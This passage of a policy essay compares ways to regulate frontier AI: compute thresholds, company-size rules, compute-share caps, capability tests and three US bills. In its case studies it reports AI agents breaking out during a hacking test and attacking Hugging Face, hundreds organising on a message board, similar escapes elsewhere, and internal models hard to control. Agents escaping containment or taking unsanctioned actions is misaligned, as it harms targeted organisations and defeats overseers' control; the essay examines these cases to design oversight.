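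Automated research would weaken the ban further. Barnett acknowledges that interviews and travel records would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. METR estimates that AI may already account for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so a ban that relies on watching a small group of people could be out of date before governments finish negotiating it. Governments would then have to monitor how companies use models internally, and a system of compute logs could help them do so.

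### Cost, intrusion and concentrated power

The cost of a share cap depends on what else the company can do with its chips. Renting the capacity of Colossus 2 would cost about $20 billion a year. If a company with that much capacity cut capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its compute, it would move more than $9 billion worth of compute a year to other uses. Some of that compute could earn money, but a company that built its data centres to train better models might not find enough customers without cutting its prices.

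A treaty would require far greater sacrifices. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI abilities, end the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. They consider this worthwhile because they think the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. Someone who put that risk at one in a million would disagree, and so might someone who thought AI progress would soon save many lives. The case for the treaty therefore depends on a forecast of danger, even though the treaty sets its limits in FLOP.

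Checking compliance would also expose private information. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would include customers' conversations, except where the company had promised not to keep them. That exception protects privacy but gives the auditor less to check. Under a treaty, inspectors from a rival government could learn about a company's methods or a military's plans, and an inspection that gives stronger assurance is likely to reveal more.

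Pacing rules would also give a few officials great power over an industry, because they could help one company by choosing which others the cap covers. Suppose a leader has 1.2 million chips, a rival has 200,000, and both use 66% of their chips to improve capabilities. Capping that share at 20% for both preserves the leader's sixfold advantage, while capping it only for the leader reduces the advantage to 1.8-fold. That might be good for competition, but both companies would have a reason to lobby the officials who decide which companies are covered.

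The treaty would concentrate power much further. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it and could change its limits. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can respond quickly. They would let the coalition impose sanctions on other countries and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. They concede that the plan creates some risk of authoritarian control, but they think the present race creates more. Countries outside the council would have to accept that judgment from the two governments that would gain most by keeping advanced AI to themselves.

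## Combining physical triggers with tests of capability

Even the strict treaty Scher and colleagues propose would miss a dangerous model trained with little compute, and a capability test finds such a model only after it exists. Most of the rules considered so far rely mainly on one anchor, and they fail in different situations. Some recent cases show where each kind of rule fails and how early it would have applied.

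### Four cases under four rules

Suppose each developer's government had adopted four rules. A compute threshold applies before any training run above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A company-size rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI development, whatever its models are like. A compute-share cap limits the share of compute those companies may use to improve capabilities. Finally, every finished model undergoes a capability test before anyone inside or outside the company uses it.

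| Case | Compute threshold | Company-size rule | Compute-share cap | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | No, at either level | Unknown (total spending not public) | Unknown, for the same reason | Yes, after training |
| 2026 Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP | No at 10²⁶, unknown at 10²⁵ | Yes, before training | Yes, all year | Yes, after training |
| Agents in the Hugging Face break-in | Unknown (training compute not public) | Yes, before training | Yes, but it would probably not restrict a security test | Too late, because they broke out during a test |
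| Anthropic's internal "Model 2" | Unknown (training compute not public) | Yes, before training | Yes, during training and research use | Yes, after training, but the result may be unclear |

None of these cases is known to have met the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Two are uncertain because OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their compute figures secret, but a regulator could order them to disclose those figures. The threshold's failure to catch the other two is harder to fix, because DeepSeek and Anthropic did use less compute.

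The company-size rule does best, covering three of the four cases before training. But covering a company achieves little if the duties the rule imposes don't fit the danger. The rule would have applied to OpenAI long before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but only a duty to isolate its tests properly would probably have helped.

A capability test could not have triggered that duty, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests. Containment rules have to apply before testing starts, so they need a trigger that a regulator can observe earlier, such as compute or spending.

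Of the four rules, only the capability test would certainly have covered DeepSeek's models, and it depends on the Chinese government running it. DeepSeek published R1's weights on release, so a foreign regulator could not have tested the model before the public could download it.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

Many duties begin at release, but Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company's August risk report described the model as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

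By November, people in both leading companies were debating whether to keep models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the sources, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some people thought the solution was to keep frontier models inside the companies for good.

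Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covers training and its own use of models. The summer's Hugging Face attack supports this, since an unreleased model took part in it. Internal models can also do a lot of work without having any customers. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

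A law that requires models to be examined only before release could make the situation worse. A company has a reason to leave a model unreleased if the examination is slow and it can earn money or speed up its research by using the model privately. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate to require independent examinations before internal use as well.

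Such a law would have to specify which internal models count. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't plan to release. Suppose a company makes 50 of these a year and a full examination takes an outside team four weeks. Examining them all would take 200 weeks of work, enough to keep four teams busy all year, mostly on versions that nobody will use again.

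A regulator could instead use the compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose, and require an examination once a version uses, say, 1% of the company's chip-hours in a month. This would cover a heavily used model like Model 2 and exempt most experiments. It would miss a model that does damage in an afternoon, as the agents at Hugging Face nearly did, so the duty to isolate tests would still have to cover every version.

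### A cheap filter and then a test

The log rule is a small example of a two-stage design. Regulators use a filter based on compute or spending to choose which developers to examine, then set each developer's obligations based on what the examiners measure. GovAI's advice to use compute only as a first filter is consistent with this design. Developers above the threshold would have to notify the regulator, protect the model's weights and isolate their tests before training ends. They would have to restrict access to the model or withhold it only if it turned out to be dangerous.

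OpenAI's release of Astra shows how the second stage, testing capability, allows narrower restrictions. In September, the company announced that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. It planned to release Astra broadly but to give only trusted testers the model's strongest hacking abilities at first. A FLOP count could not have supported this restriction, because it does not show which ability is dangerous.

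Where to put the filter depends on how many dangerous models are below it. In an invented example, developers train 480 models in a year, of which 16 are dangerous. Of the 20 models that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, 8 are dangerous. Of the 60 that use between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, 6 are dangerous, and of the 400 that use less than 10²⁵, 2 are dangerous.

| | Filter at 10²⁶ FLOP | Filter at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
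| Models examined | 20 | 80 |
| Dangerous models examined | 8 | 14 |
| Dangerous models missed | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless models examined | 12 | 66 |

Lowering the filter cuts the number of missed models from 8 to 2 and raises the number of needless examinations from 12 to 66. At $500,000 each, the 60 extra examinations cost $30 million, or $5 million for each of the 6 additional dangerous models they find. That is cheap if such a model could do a billion dollars of damage. Examining the other 400 models would cost $200 million and find only 2 more, at $100 million each.

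A better test cannot make up for a filter that is set too high. If examiners recognise only 80% of the dangerous models they see, they will find about 11 with the filter at 10²⁵, while a perfect test with the filter at 10²⁶ would find 8.

But the lower filter works only if the agency has enough staff to examine the additional models. Suppose it can do 30 examinations a year. With the filter at 10²⁶, it examines all 20 models and finds the 8 dangerous ones among them. If it lowered the filter and examined 30 of the 80 models at random, it would find only about 5. If it instead examined the 20 largest and a random 10 of the rest, it would find 9 on average. A quick automated test of all 80 might do better still by identifying which ones deserve the full examination.

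A legislature could also cover a model if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or if its developer spends more than $1 billion a year. This rule would cover every Claude model from 2026, however little compute it took, but might miss DeepSeek's models. The European Commission could cover those by using its power to designate models below its compute threshold, and officials could look for candidates by routinely testing newly published weights.

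### When a model improves after its test

A capability test measures what a model can do with the time and software the testers give it. Researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) that users increasingly get more out of a model than its developer found. They call any measure based on a model's own capability profile "model-level governance". Such governance becomes less effective when developers miss a dangerous ability, when they find one but cannot suppress it, or when missing one does more harm than before. The paper concentrates on the first problem.

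More inference compute is one cause. Qwen3-4B, a small model with published weights, performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a new inference-scaling method. Software around the model is another cause. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Once someone knows how to build such software, others can copy it freely.

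Restricted assets, such as unpublished data on pathogens, are the hardest for examiners to account for because examiners may not have access to them. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. With a gain of that size, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, one-hundredth of the European threshold, could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model on the task in question.

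Examiners can partly adapt by testing what an attacker could get out of a model with a set budget and time, such as $10,000 and a month, rather than looking for the most the model could ever do. They can also repeat the test when someone publishes a better method. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold, and want new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

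Goemans and colleagues then consider four kinds of governance that do not start from the model. System governance would put duties on companies that build products on other developers' models, if the product is much more capable than the model alone. An agency would struggle to identify these few companies among so many. Entity governance, which Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, covers the whole developer and could require an extra review before a company greatly increases a model's reasoning time. This approach has little effect on people who use published weights, can favour established companies, and may become a paperwork exercise.

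Agent governance concerns what AI agents may do without supervision and how they interact. It could include giving each agent an identity, limiting what it can access and setting rules for communication between agents. The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for it, because testing a single agent would not have shown that hundreds would organise on a message board.

Under cloud governance, companies that rent out chips would verify their customers and look for suspicious use. This approach faces the greatest practical obstacles, because customers have contractual and legal rights to privacy and dangerous use may look ordinary. In the earlier example, someone who asks a thousand questions about a weapon at a dollar each spends $1,000, which no cloud company would notice. Goemans and colleagues think several weak signals together, such as a jump in inference compute and a warning from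 an automatic filter, might justify a closer look, unless a verified customer has a legitimate reason for both.

One objection to their argument is that the base model still limits what better software or longer thinking can achieve. Big Sleep and similar systems used models at or near the frontier, so a regulator who monitors those models still covers the most important ones. Goemans and colleagues accept this for the most advanced abilities, but reply that more people can do serious harm as cheaper models improve. This seems right for dangers that have an upper limit, such as help with a known pathogen, and it is a reason not to rely only on rules for developers. If companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders, they can stop an attacker even when regulators don't know about the attacker's model.

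### The three federal bills

Congress has moved towards two-stage rules, though it doesn't call them that. As introduced in the House in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and adds duties as a company's revenue and spending rise. The lowest tier has no revenue test. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes this as a correction to an earlier draft bill, under which a well-funded lab with no revenue would have had no duties.

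The second stage depends on an assessment of danger. Companies in the top tier must hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time.

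*Congress moves at tech pace* puts only about five companies in the top tier. A developer that trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP but spent $8 billion over three years would not need a verification organisation, just a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. The bill's second stage is therefore weakest for a company that has just reached the frontier.

The July bill did close one of California's gaps by counting loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody dies or is injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if it had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's smaller models would still have been exempt, because the definition covers only models above that threshold.

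Trahan has since revised the bill. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
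| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Tests against government standards before internal use or release |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Officials could limit growth in capabilities or in inputs |

Hashim and colleagues describe what the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts require but give no FLOP or dollar threshold for either. The thresholds will determine whether the requirements apply to a developer like DeepSeek. The event that triggers an examination also matters. Model 2 would have needed no approval under a licence required only for release, but the SAFE AI Act's tests would have applied to it.

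The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep within limits on either inputs or capabilities. If tests stopped registering improvements, as Anthropic found with Model 2, officials could limit research compute instead. They could switch to limiting measured capability if better methods made a compute limit meaningless. This flexibility is probably the draft's greatest strength, but it also means officials could set either kind of limit wrongly.

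The bill's greatest weakness is delay. The Secretary of Commerce could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, any compute threshold in the law would be about five times too high by then. At 27-fold a year, the top of the range implied by METR's findings, it would be 140 times too high. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes", but any compute threshold would need updating before most of the bill's measures took effect.

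### Keeping the filter current

Legislators can keep a filter current through scheduled reviews, an automatic formula or an official's discretion. Reviews are the easiest to defend politically, because companies get notice and the public can see the reasons, but they are slow. The July FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, and a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A change that became necessary just after one review might therefore wait two and a half years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall almost 16-fold in that time.

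Even then, the official in charge could only raise the threshold, although the bill requires the review to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. One argument for this limit is that it stops an agency from steadily extending its reach to smaller companies. But if a dangerous capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 required a ninth as much two years later, the official could only publish a decision not to raise the threshold.

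Some legislators want even tighter control. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of a covered system but require Congress to approve it by joint resolution. This would keep the decision with elected politicians, but a busy or divided Congress would leave the old definition in force.

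An automatic formula avoids the wait. A law could set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and cut it to a third every year. But legislators would have to choose the rate in advance. If the right cut were to a tenth each year, the threshold would be 11 times as high as it should be after two years. If the right cut were only to a half, the threshold would be a little under half what it should be after two years, and examiners would waste time on harmless models.

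Even a formula that lowers the threshold at the right rate can become unworkable, because it covers more and more developers. After five years of threefold annual cuts, the threshold would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than it took to train Llama 3 8B in 2024, and a great many developers might be able to afford such a run by then. Tying the threshold to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady but miss dangerous models trained with less compute. The formula therefore needs a lower limit, below which the government relies on other protections.

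Letting officials use their discretion is the fastest method, and the quarterly reviews proposed in California would rely on it. It requires officials who understand the technology. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for doing little to provide them. Discretion also invites lobbying. American export rules changed direction repeatedly in two years although the chip supply chain hardly changed, and a compute threshold that one official could move would be open to the same pressure.

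Physical triggers and capability tests work better together, and the default outcome when nobody acts may matter more than who has the power to change the threshold. Under the July bill, the threshold stays where it is if officials do nothing, so neglect and lobbying both tend to reduce oversight as training methods improve. A law could reverse this by lowering the threshold each year unless the regulator published evidence that the compute needed for dangerous abilities had not fallen. Companies would then have a reason to disclose their training compute and test results, because the threshold would drop without that evidence.
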